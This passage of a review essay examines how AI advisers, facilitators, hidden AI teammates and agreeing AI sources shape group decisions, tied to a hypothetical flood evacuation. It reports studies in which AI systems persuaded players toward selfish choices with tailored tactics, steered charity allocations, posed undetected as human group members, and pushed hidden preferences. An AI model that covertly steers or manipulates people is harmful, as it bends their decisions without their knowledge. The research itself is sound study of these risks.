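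None of the studies of AI warnings and voices described here tested this. No experiment seems to have combined an AI voice on a broadcast, a small group and a decision in a crisis either. Researchers could run one by giving many groups of five the same recorded warning and asking each group to decide whether to stay or leave. In some groups, each person would hear it through headphones without knowing what the others heard. In others, they would wear headphones but know that everyone was hearing the same thing. The rest would listen together to a loudspeaker.

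A difference between the two kinds of headphone group would show the effect of common knowledge. Any further difference in the loudspeaker group would probably come from seeing how the others reacted. The researchers would also want to know what each person thought before the discussion, but asking people to write it down could make them less likely to follow the group, as it did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

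## AI advisers in a flood game played by groups

Private assistants can give five people the same advice without any of them knowing it, so no one can tell how many others are about to act on it. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a group. In the study, 1,283 people played an online flood game in 307 small groups. About two thirds of the players had a private AI adviser that urged them to do either more or less for the group.

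### The collective risk game

In a collective risk game, people pay individually to prevent a loss that would hit all of them. Researchers often use it as a model of climate change. In this version, each of five players gets 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The group needs 30 tokens in the pool, an average of six per player, to prevent a flood. If it falls short, there is an 80% chance of a flood, which would take everyone's tokens for that round. If there is no flood, players keep the tokens they held back.

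The game lasted five rounds, and players received new tokens each round. Each token they kept was worth five cents, on top of a $3 fee for taking part. After each round, players saw the group's total but not who had given what, and they couldn't talk to each other. If a player dropped out, the target fell by six.

What a player should do depends on the other four.

| The other four give | One player gives | Group total | Tokens that player can expect to keep |
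|---|---|---|---|
| 6 each | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 6 each | 3 | 27 | 1.4 |
| 6 each | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| 7 each | 7 | 35 | 3 |
| 7 each | 3 | 31 | 7 |

If the others each give 6, a player who gives 3 holds back 7 tokens but has only a 20% chance of keeping them, for an expected 1.4 tokens. Giving 6 is better even for someone who cares only about money. But if the others each give 7, the group reaches its target with a token to spare even when that player gives 3, so the player loses nothing by holding back.

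Advice that helps one player can leave everyone worse off if the whole group follows it. Suppose all five players plan to give 7 tokens, and each has an adviser that suggests giving 3 fewer. If only one player listens, the total is 32, and that player keeps 6 tokens instead of 3. If all five listen, the total is 20, and each can expect to keep only 1.2.

One participant reasoned this way while chatting with the AI. The group had reached 31 when this player gave 8, so the player thought giving 7 might still leave it at 30. That is correct as long as nobody else gives less for the same reason.

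The tokens could be sandbags in the flooded building. Suppose it takes 30 to keep the water out of the stairwell, and each of the five people can carry up to ten. An assistant might tell its owner to save some strength for the walk out. That may be sensible advice if only one assistant gives it, but if all five do, the group could end up with too few sandbags.

### Six versions of the game

Møller and colleagues randomly assigned whole groups to six conditions, with about 50 groups in each. Control players made one choice per round, within 30 seconds. In the fixed-message groups, players made an initial choice, read a short message recommending high contributions, and then confirmed or changed their choice. In the other four conditions, players chatted with an LLM for at least 30 seconds between their initial and final choices. The LLM had access to each player's initial choice and contributions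 in earlier rounds.

The cooperative adviser tried to get players to give more, and the selfish adviser tried to get them to give less. In half of the groups with each adviser, the researchers also tailored the advice to the player's values, which they had measured with nine questions about splitting money with a stranger. One question offered these options:

- $480 each
- $540 for the player and $280 for the stranger
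- $480 for the player and $80 for the stranger

Players who usually chose the even split counted as cooperative, and those who usually took the most money counted as individualistic. The study had no competitive players, who would have given up money to get further ahead of the stranger. The tailored cooperative adviser appealed to cooperative players' sense of duty and to individualistic players' interest in protecting their own earnings. The tailored selfish adviser warned cooperative players that others would exploit them and played down the risk of a flood to individualistic players.

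### What happened to the groups

| Condition | Times the group reached its target (out of 5) | Average contribution (tokens) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

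Control groups reached their target in three out of four rounds. Groups with the tailored selfish adviser reached it in only about two out of five, although their average contribution was less than one token lower. Control players gave an average of 6.3 tokens when they needed six, so their margin was small.

The selfish adviser was instructed to maximise its user's earnings, but its users earned 14 to 19 cents less than players with no adviser. Cooperative advice raised the bonus by only three or four cents, because players had to give more tokens to prevent more floods. No condition came close to the $1 each that a group would have earned by giving exactly six tokens per player every time.

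Tailoring made little difference to the effect of cooperative advice over the whole game, but it seems to have made selfish advice more damaging. This is surprising because personalisation added little to one-to-one political persuasion. However, only the tailored adviser's instructions included persuasion tactics for each type of player, and these tactics might have worked just as well on players of the other type. The researchers could have tested this by giving some players the advice meant for the other type.

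Groups with an AI adviser also ended up smaller, averaging about 4.1 people compared with 4.6 in the control condition, judging by the numbers of players and games. Perhaps more people gave up when they had to chat in every round. If the less patient players left, those who remained may not be fully comparable with the control players. But groups with cooperative and selfish advisers were almost the same size on average, so this is unlikely to explain the difference between those two conditions.

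### Is selfish advice more powerful?

Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish persuasion had larger and longer-lasting effects than cooperative persuasion, and warn that bad actors could use this to undermine collective action. The raw figures do look lopsided. Groups given selfish advice had between 1.2 and 1.7 fewer successful rounds than control groups, while groups given cooperative advice had about half a round more.

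But the selfish adviser also suggested bigger changes. It usually suggested giving two or three tokens fewer, while the cooperative adviser usually suggested giving one more. Cooperative advice raised the average contribution by about 0.3 tokens, and selfish advice lowered it by 0.7 to 0.9, so both shifted contributions by roughly 0.3 tokens for each token of change suggested. On this rough calculation, players yielded to both advisers about equally, and the selfish one had a larger effect because it suggested bigger changes.

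The experiment can't show that selfish advice is more persuasive than cooperative advice when the requests are the same size, though it may be. People may not respond in proportion to what an adviser asks for, and a cooperative adviser that asked for three extra tokens might have got none. Players did push back more when the AI suggested giving more, and someone already giving six tokens could fairly object to covering for others.

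Advice also had more room to lower the groups' success than to raise it. Control groups reached their target 3.75 times out of five on average, so perfect advice could have added only 1.25 successes, while terrible advice could have removed all 3.75.

Among players with cooperative values, only selfish advice clearly moved contributions away from the control level, while among individualistic players only the tailored cooperative advice did. Each adviser may have had the most influence on people who weren't already inclined to do what it advised. This is tentative because the numbers of the two types of player were very uneven, but the asymmetry might be smaller in a population with more individualistic people.

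The AI conditions may also have changed people's choices simply by giving them time to reconsider, which the control players didn't have. But the fixed-message groups could also change their minds, and they reached their target 3.76 times, almost exactly as often as the control groups. So reconsidering probably made little difference by itself, unless the message and the pause had opposite effects. A neutral chat, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used, would have been a better comparison.

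An older experiment on lying provides better evidence of an asymmetry. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning more money for higher numbers. Some first read advice encouraging either honesty or dishonesty, written by a person or by GPT-J, an early and fairly small LLM. Advice to lie increased lying, but advice to be honest didn't increase honesty. This held for both human and AI advice, so whatever caused the asymmetry wasn't particular to AI.

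A likely reason is that advice to lie gives people an excuse for something they were already tempted to do. Other people also seem to accept such excuses. In a later experiment by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, evaluators could pay to punish someone who had acted selfishly. They punished selfishness less when an adviser had encouraged it, and more when an adviser had encouraged generosity, than when there had been no advice. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no difference.

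Players in the flood game didn't need to give each other an excuse for holding back, since nobody could see who had done so. In the building, neighbours would see who was carrying sandbags. Someone who wanted to stop could say their assistant had told them to rest, and the others might accept it.

### How long the effects lasted

The cooperative adviser had a clear effect in the first round, but the effect soon faded. The selfish adviser's effect remained statistically significant throughout the game.

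This doesn't show that selfish advice keeps affecting people for longer after it stops, because both advisers talked to players in every round. To test that, the researchers would have to switch off the advisers after a round or two and see what players do.

Players also reacted to each other. If selfish advice pulls the first total down to 25, everyone learns that the group isn't contributing enough. Some may decide that giving is pointless and cut back further, even if they ignore the AI's later advice. Part of the lasting effect of selfish advice could therefore come from lost confidence in the other players. Once a group reliably reaches 30, giving more only wastes tokens, so a sensible player would ignore the cooperative adviser and its effect would fade.

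The benefit of cooperative advice may not have faded completely. Groups with the untailored cooperative adviser reached their target 0.54 more times per game than control groups. If all of that gain had come in the first round, the success rate in that round would have had to rise by 54 percentage points. It seems more likely that a smaller benefit continued in later rounds, and that about 50 groups per condition were too few to detect it in any single round.

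Møller and colleagues say the fading fits earlier research, but at least one of the studies they cite is weak evidence of fading. In *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas*, Renoux, Correia and colleagues (2025) had 265 people play farmers who pay into a fund to stop a pest from spreading. Each played with four computer-controlled farmers but was told they were human. After six of the 15 rounds, a cartoon bot reminded some players how the game worked. These players gave an average of 3.62 coins in the rounds just after a reminder, while players without the bot gave 3.22 in the same rounds. The difference between the two groups' final savings was not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that the effect was short-lived.

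But the players with reminders finished with 5.2 fewer coins on average. If the reminders had affected only the six rounds that followed them, the gap would have been about 2.4 coins. The estimates therefore give no sign that the effect faded, but they are too uncertain to establish an effect over the whole game.

### Advisers that made little difference

Other experiments have found that AI advisers do little to increase cooperation. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because those advisers gave information or helped with strategy, while theirs tried to persuade.

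*The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation. In the study, 484 people played two-player games, and some of them could ask a chatbot for help with their decisions. Having the chatbot didn't significantly change how much people cooperated, but players without one saw those who had one as more competitive and less warm.

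Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied an AI adviser with no goal of its own. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others received no advice. People found the AI much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

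The AI mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. When the researchers asked the same model directly how much to donate, it gave away the full £97 all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. By contrast, the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment had a persuasive goal, and it raised donations. An adviser that people already trust may therefore have little effect until somebody gives it a persuasive goal.

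In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), Babin and Chauhan found that people cooperated more after human advice than after AI advice in several one-off games, and were willing to pay more for the human advice.

An AI can also greatly increase cooperation when it is one of the players. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with GPT-5.2. In each round, a player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Chatting with the AI before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and one chat was enough.

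Møller and colleagues seem wrong to list this study among those suggesting that AI has little or no effect on cooperation. But the study doesn't show that an adviser could have the same effect. An AI player can promise to cooperate and then do it, and the other player can see whether it did. An adviser in the flood game has no tokens to give, and it can't make the other four players contribute even if it tells a player that they will.

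### One adviser or five

A single adviser that spoke openly to the whole group could recommend six tokens each. As with a broadcast, this advice would be common knowledge, and a player who expected the others to follow it would do best to follow it too. Five private advisers could all recommend six tokens without any player knowing that the others had received the same advice.

*Worse Together* (2026) provides some related evidence from AI agents that act on people's behalf. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinator serve everyone, in four test environments. Separate agents often did worse, partly because they left work unfinished or failed to pass on requests. The size and direction of the difference depended on the model and the task. These agents did the work themselves, so the result may not apply to people who only receive advice.

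Talking could also help people who have separate advisers. Møller and colleagues review earlier research which found that players generally coordinate better when they can communicate, for example by saying how much they plan to give. The five neighbours could compare what their assistants had told them, and if all five had advised doing less, they would easily notice the problem. They could then agree to carry six sandbags each and see whether everyone did.

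The neighbours would also have far more to lose than the players. A player who gave three fewer tokens stood to gain 15 cents, and a flood cost each player less than 50 cents. Larger stakes might make people more reluctant to hold back, but they might also make selfish advice more tempting, since someone who is exhausted and frightened has a much stronger reason to leave the sandbags to the other four than a player had to keep three tokens.

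## AI facilitators and undisclosed AI members in groups of three

Unlike the players in the flood game, the five neighbours can talk to each other, and an AI system might take part in their conversation. It could act as a facilitator, summing up what people have said and asking what they think, or join a group chat as another member, perhaps without anyone knowing it is an AI. Researchers have tested both roles, mostly in groups of three.

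### Dividing money among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three people to help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. The Google DeepMind team counts 879 participants, but some took part twice, so there were 846 individuals.

Each group went through three rounds, with three different charities in each. Each member first privately divided a budget among the three charities. The group then discussed the choice by text for five minutes, and each member privately divided the budget again. Members didn't have to agree, but groups that agreed more had more say over where the real money went.

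The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much the members' figures for the same charity differ with how much all the group's figures differ from each other. They converted it to a scale on which 100 means three identical splits and 25 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, members of one group told each other that they had started with splits of 60/20/20, 45/30/25 and 40/30/30, which gives a score of about 75.

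The score does not depend on which charity gets the money. Three people who give everything to orphans score 100, as do three who give everything to ocean conservation.

In the first experiment, 68 groups had a different AI facilitator in each round (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini). All three models had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second experiment, 225 groups completed one round without AI and one round with each of two Gemini-based facilitators. One facilitator summarised the discussion and pointed out common ground. The other looked for problems, such as a quiet member or a hasty agreement, and mostly responded with questions.

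| Second experiment | No AI | AI that summarised | AI that asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Discussion greatly increased agreement, but neither facilitator clearly increased it further. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive though not significant, but in their own averages, agreement rose slightly less with the AI that asked questions than with no AI. There was also little room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without AI ended in complete agreement.

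The task may have been too easy to show what a facilitator can do. All three members had the same information about the charities, whereas one of the five neighbours knows something about the north road that the others don't. Alsobay and colleagues tested LLM facilitators in groups whose members held different facts. Parisi and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that facilitation may not reliably improve group performance.

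### Steering without a goal

The AI facilitators seemed to change where some of the money went. In the second experiment, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less after a discussion with the AI that asked questions, and 3.8 points less after one with the AI that summarised, than after a discussion without AI. Neither facilitator had been told to favour or oppose a charity, and their instructions forbade them to introduce ideas of their own.

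The sums were small. The charity received $712 from the second experiment and, by a rough calculation, would have received about $65 more without any facilitators.

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators steered groups by repeating what people had said. When an AI restates an unusual proposal, the figures become a reference point for later discussion and may seem more legitimate. In one group from the first experiment, a member wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to orphans. Another had split everything between the animal charities but was willing to change, and the first then said that 50/50 would be fine too. The Gemini facilitator turned the 50/50 split into a formal proposal. It asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, then asked the members to confirm, and the group agreed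 to give the orphans nothing.

That group might have reached the same decision on its own, so a transcript can't prove that the AI steered it. The members of a single group can't detect a shift of this size either, because they don't know what they would have decided without the AI.

Repetition also doesn't explain why the women's charity lost money. If a facilitator repeats unusually high and unusually low proposals equally often, their effects should roughly cancel out across many groups. For the average to fall, the AI would have to repeat low proposals for this charity more often than high ones, or make them more convincing.

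The steering result is exploratory because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis as a test. Nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons, and about one of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for the women's charity passed a much stricter threshold, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But members of a group tend to end up with similar splits, and a test that treats them as three independent people would overstate the certainty. The comparison also used people's final allocations rather than the change from their first ones, so some of the gap could have existed before the discussion.

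GPT-5 mini steered one group more openly in the first experiment, where the instructions didn't forbid suggestions. It offered three ready-made splits before anyone had stated a view, and the first person to choose picked one of them. If the radio system in the flood began a discussion by listing "stay" and "take the north road", the five people might never consider moving to a higher floor.

### Feeling included

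When asked, participants clearly favoured discussions with an AI facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, for example by making sure everyone was heard.

The measurements don't show that AI made the discussions more inclusive. With an AI present, the three people's messages were no more evenly distributed, and they sent about one fewer message in total. Straight after each discussion, they rated how well they had been heard almost identically with and without AI. They reported feeling more included only when they explained their preference at the end.

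Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but message counts are a limited test of fairness. A person who sends few messages can still have their view taken seriously, and a good summary may help with that. A better test would be whether each person's suggestions reached the final decision.

The paper also reports that participants trusted the process more with an AI. However, none of the survey questions it lists are about trust, so this may be an inference from participants' preferences and comments.

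In the first experiment, people liked Gemini and GPT-5 mini better than Claude Haiku. These two each wrote more than 530 words per discussion, roughly five times as much as the three people combined, while Haiku wrote about 226. Agreement rose by 28 points with Haiku, 26 with Gemini and 17 with GPT-5 mini. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the models, but they are no evidence that the most popular facilitators were the most effective.

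People who said they cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer having no AI. The same may be true of the five neighbours, who care a great deal about getting out alive. They might welcome a facilitator without knowing whether it was helping.

### A teammate nobody knows is an AI

The participants in the charity study knew that the facilitator was an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied undisclosed AI members. They had 905 people hold ten-minute text discussions in groups of three. Some groups were entirely human, while others had one or two AI members. Each member appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and participants learned about the AIs only at the end.

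Each AI was either supportive, encouraging people and looking for agreement, or contrarian, questioning ideas and raising objections. Some groups discussed a film plot or a moral dilemma about a driverless car. The others did a survival exercise set after a plane crash in a remote, freezing wilderness. Of the three tasks, this was the most like an emergency.

In the survival exercise, participants ranked 12 salvaged items by how much they would help people survive, and a ranking by experts served as the correct answer. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed them with their group, and then ranked them alone again. The experiment therefore measured how discussion changed individual judgments, not the quality of a joint decision.

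Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, give a closer analysis of 212 people who did the exercise, apparently as part of the same experiment. They scored each ranking by adding up how many places each of the 12 items was from its position in the expert ranking. A perfect ranking scores 0 and an exactly reversed one scores 72. Before the discussion, participants averaged 46, little better than the average of about 48 for random rankings.

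| | Three people | Two people and a supportive AI | Two people and a contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-ranking error after discussion | 43.2 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| Places off per item | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Psychological safety | comparison group | no clear difference | 0.67 lower |
| Discussion quality | comparison group | 0.59 higher | 0.86 lower |

(The bottom two rows are from the larger experiment and aren't specific to the survival exercise. They are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.)

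In a survey, participants rated psychological safety, the feeling that they could speak up, admit a mistake or take a risk without the group holding it against them. Two researchers who didn't know which groups included an AI rated the quality of the discussions.

People with a contrarian AI teammate felt less safe and had discussions that raters considered worse, yet they produced the most accurate survival rankings. After adjusting for people's first attempts and how they took part in the discussion, Yan and colleagues estimate that a contrarian AI reduced the error by 9.7 points compared with an all-human group. They estimate a reduction of 3.9 points for a supportive AI, which could be due to chance.

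The ratings and the accuracy scores could diverge because the raters judged how well people shared ideas, engaged with each other and combined their ideas. A discussion could do well on all three and still end with the group ranking a useless item near the top.

Yan and colleagues think that disagreement made people reason more carefully. Some evidence supports this: people who correctly applied survival principles more often during the discussion also gave better rankings afterwards. But the AI may simply have repeated answers from its training data. The exercise dates from 1987 and researchers have used it widely, so the training data for GPT-5, the model behind the AI teammates, may well have included the expert ranking or explanations of it. In one example, the contrarian AI pointed out that a lighter had no fluid and that sparks and steel wool would make a fire.

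The supportive AI ran on the same model, so the contrarian one can't have done better because it knew more, but a greater willingness to correct people might explain the result. If two people put the compass first, an AI instructed to look for consensus may agree with them, while one instructed to object can explain why they are wrong. To separate the effects of knowledge and disagreement, researchers could give contrarian AIs a false ranking to defend. People should still improve if disagreement alone helps, but get worse if they were mostly learning from the AI.

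These results may not justify having an AI argue with people in an emergency, perhaps as an official dissenter. Lower psychological safety did these groups little harm because everyone had read the same description of the crash. In the flood, an argumentative AI in the group chat could make the neighbour who saw water over the culvert reluctant to speak, and the group might then not learn the fact it most needs.

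### Failing to spot the AI

Participants correctly identified only 31% of their AI teammates and mistook 28% of their human teammates for AIs.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined these judgments more closely for 786 people. They also seem to come from the same experiment, so this is not an independent replication. Overall, they couldn't tell AIs from humans better than chance, and knowing more about AI didn't noticeably help. The reasons they gave for thinking a teammate was an AI tended to be fast replies, repetition or disagreement, which were poor clues.

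The AIs' more varied vocabulary, more positive tone and less frequent use of small grammatical words were better clues. A statistical model that used such features identified the AI in 95% of groups with two people and one AI, compared with 33% for a random guess.

This doesn't mean that software could reliably protect the neighbours' group chat. The model learned from conversations with these particular AIs, and a different AI, or the same one with different instructions, might write differently. The test also assumed that every group had exactly one AI, so the model only had to choose which of the three members was most likely to be the AI. The participants didn't know that any AIs were present.

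The AIs' behavior affected how much people trusted them. On a seven-point scale, people gave supportive AIs an average trust rating of 5.57, about the same as the 5.47 they gave other humans. They gave contrarian AIs 4.87, even though those AIs seem to have helped people most in the survival exercise.

Yan and colleagues found that the AIs' styles still affected psychological safety and discussion quality after they adjusted for how well people detected AIs. They conclude that disclosure alone isn't enough to protect people. The finding is plausible, because a teammate who keeps objecting is discouraging whether or not it is human. But the experiment didn't test disclosure. Privately suspecting that Stuart is an AI is different from having the organisers tell everyone, because a group that has been told can discuss how far to trust him.

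### A seat at the table

A group can also give an AI more or less weight depending on where it appears in the conversation. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, call this interface-driven social prominence. They tested it with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair had three video-call discussions with Lisa, a GPT-4o voice agent with a cartoon-like human appearance. Participants started with assigned preferences and didn't know that Lisa had one too. In a discussion about building a school on Mars, for instance, Lisa's preference was to make cultural and creative spaces the top priority.

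The researchers used a different layout for each discussion:

- In the "roundtable" layout, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak during a lull.
- In the "peripheral" layout, she sat outside the circle and could raise a hand, but couldn't speak until someone invited her in.
- In the "breakout" layout, each person could leave the main discussion to talk with Lisa in a private room.

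Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Lisa had influenced the final decision, and the ratings didn't differ clearly between layouts. With only 18 pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The ratings also measure only the influence people notice, and the researchers' observations suggest that participants noticed less of it in the private rooms.

When Lisa was at the table, participants' politeness gave her chances to push her own preference. Some treated her like a third colleague, and even pairs who had been ignoring her asked for her opinion when the conversation flagged. Participants also often asked her to check a conclusion they had already reached, which gave her another chance. But they also challenged her together and pointed out her biases. The option to send her away made little difference, because most pairs who invited her in from the periphery let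 her stay at the table.

In the private rooms, people usually asked a specific question and accepted an answer that seemed relevant and supportive. Lisa could then add her own preference to their idea. For example, one pair had agreed to focus a school course on cultural experiences. When one of them suggested a Japanese tea ceremony to Lisa, she proposed linking it to trade routes and resources. When the pair met again, trade shaped the rest of their discussion.

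Participants also chose what to bring back from the private rooms. This filtered out some of Lisa's suggestions, but it also let them use her against each other. In one pair, each partner separately asked her for help defeating the other's argument. Participants sometimes claimed that Lisa supported their side when she may not have.

This suggests that a private assistant used by one of the five neighbours could also influence the other four. Its user might repeat its suggestion as their own idea, and the others would then judge it as advice from a neighbour they trust.

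### Shaping a discussion or arguing for an option

A member can influence a group by giving reasons for an option, while a facilitator can also do so through what it repeats, whom it asks to speak and when it declares agreement. If an AI member says that the north road is dry, the neighbour who saw the culvert can contradict it. If an AI facilitator says, "Most of you want to leave, and the main worry is the dark," it may have summarised most of the discussion accurately but left out her warning. She might notice the omission, but the other four have less reason to.

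An AI with a clear goal or better information can probably change minds faster by arguing than by shaping the discussion, but shaping the discussion may be harder to resist because it doesn't look like advocacy. These experiments can't show which has more influence, because the charity facilitators had no preferred outcome and the survival exercise measured ranking errors rather than shifts towards an option. A direct comparison would give a facilitator and an ordinary AI member the same hidden goal and measure which one moved groups further. Lisa combined the two approaches by arguing for her preference and reworking other people's ideas to fit it.

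A developer checking for either kind of influence would need to measure satisfaction, agreement and the decision itself. In the charity study, people preferred having an AI, their agreement barely changed, and one charity received less money. A developer who measured only satisfaction or only agreement would have missed the drop in donations and concluded that the facilitators were a success or made no difference, depending on the measure.

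Parisi and colleagues warn that developers often train and choose models according to what people prefer. If people rate a facilitator higher when it makes them feel included, training may make it better at creating that feeling without making the discussion fairer.

The task in the charity study had no correct answer, so a shift away from one charity is evidence of steering but not of a mistake. A test of the flood radio would need scenarios in which the researchers know whether the road is safe.

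It would also need to measure how long groups take. Every charity discussion had a five-minute limit, so the study couldn't establish whether the facilitators helped people agree sooner. In the flood, asking all five neighbours to explain their reasoning might bring out the warning about the culvert, or it might use up the time they had left to leave safely.

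## When several AI voices agree

Suppose the five neighbours hear from the radio, a weather app and one neighbour's phone assistant that the north road is dry. This agreement could sway them for the two reasons Deutsch and Gerard identified in human groups. Three sources look like three pieces of evidence, and contradicting three voices is more awkward than contradicting one.

### Three answers from one model

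Agreement among the three systems is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose the neighbours initially think the road is equally likely to be dry or flooded, and each system is right 70% of the time. After one answer of "dry", the probability that the road is dry rises to 70%.

If the systems err independently, all three will report "dry" 34.3% of the time when the road is dry (0.7³) and 2.7% of the time when it is flooded (0.3³). Agreement on "dry" therefore raises the probability that the road is dry to about 93%. But if all three are copies of one model using the same data and always give the same answer, the probability stays at 70% because the second and third answers add no information.

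Independent systems would also disagree often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that adding competent, independent advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes splits more common. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all agree only 37% of the time. If advisers of that quality almost never disagree, they probably aren't independent. The neighbours would need a long record of answers to notice this, which they can't collect in one night.

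Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the road is dry, two wrong answers always match, so the relevant measure is how often the models are wrong at the same time.

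*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. With errors that similar, averaging three equally good forecasts is only about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes it from earlier research. A surprising event pushes everyone's errors the same way, so the gap might be smaller if people and models answered the same questions.

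People don't seem to discount agreement that comes from a shared source. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement came from a shared source as when it came from independent primary sources. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar with AI advice based on two kinds of input, which the same model had assessed separately. The researchers fixed the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not predict accuracy. Yet seeing matching assessments made participants follow the advice more and catch fewer of its errors.

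### Three agents against one person

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the number of AI agents affects persuasion when the content of the discussion stays the same. In the study, 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five agents. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved opinions 0.16 points the other way. Five agents were no more persuasive than three.

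Participants who faced more agents reported more pressure to agree, but they didn't report being more influenced by the information. When asked directly, one of 31 participants mentioned pressure with a single agent, four of 33 with three agents and six of 30 with five. One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique. Some of this pressure may have come from the host, another AI agent, which pointed out that the others agreed. The experiment was small, and although the pressure grew with the number of agents on both topics, opinions clearly differed on only one.

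Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how the agents' positions aligned. Each of 127 people in the UK and the US joined a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Each group discussed one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one question of value, such as whether customers must always tip in restaurants. The human participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

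In one condition, all three agents argued against the participant's initial view throughout. In another, one agent opposed that view and two supported it. In the third, one agent opposed it from the start, and the other two switched to opposing it in the third and fourth rounds.

| Change by the end of the chat | All three opposed | One opposed, two supported | Gradually turned against |
|---|---|---|---|
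| Factual: size of opinion change, in either direction | 39 | 28 | 24 |
| Factual: net move away from initial view | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Factual: rise in confidence | 22 | 14 | 28 |
| Factual: switched sides at least once | 46% | 26% | 37% |
| Value: size of opinion change, in either direction | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Value: net move away from initial view | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Value: rise in confidence | 10 | 11 | 11 |
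| Value: switched sides at least once | 12% | 9% | 9% |

(The point changes follow from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model. A negative net move means that people became more committed to their initial view.)

On factual questions, people's opinions changed most when all three agents disagreed with them, but not always in the agents' direction. Some people became more committed to their original view, and many moved back and forth. The net shift towards the agents was only slightly larger than with a single opponent. That difference could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in how many people switched sides.

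People also became more confident in every condition, even when all the agents disagreed with them. On factual questions, confidence rose most when the agents gradually changed sides, and by the end the rise was clearly larger than with one steady opponent. One participant explained, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." But the researchers had scripted the agents' changes of side, so those changes were not evidence about the right answer.

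Participants trusted the three united agents less than the divided ones, and some suspected that the agreement was scripted. People may be less suspicious in an emergency, because a radio station, a weather app and a phone assistant have different names and voices, and nobody sees them together in one chat window.

The experiment had no comparison group without AI, so some of the change may come from answering the same question five times. The agents also opposed people's answers whether those answers were right or wrong, and the results measure how far people moved, not whether they became more accurate. On value questions, the pattern of agreement among the agents made almost no difference. If this carries over to a crisis, several assistants in agreement would have more effect on whether the neighbours believe the road is dry than on whether they are willing to leave behind someone who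 can't walk.

### An AI that changes its mind

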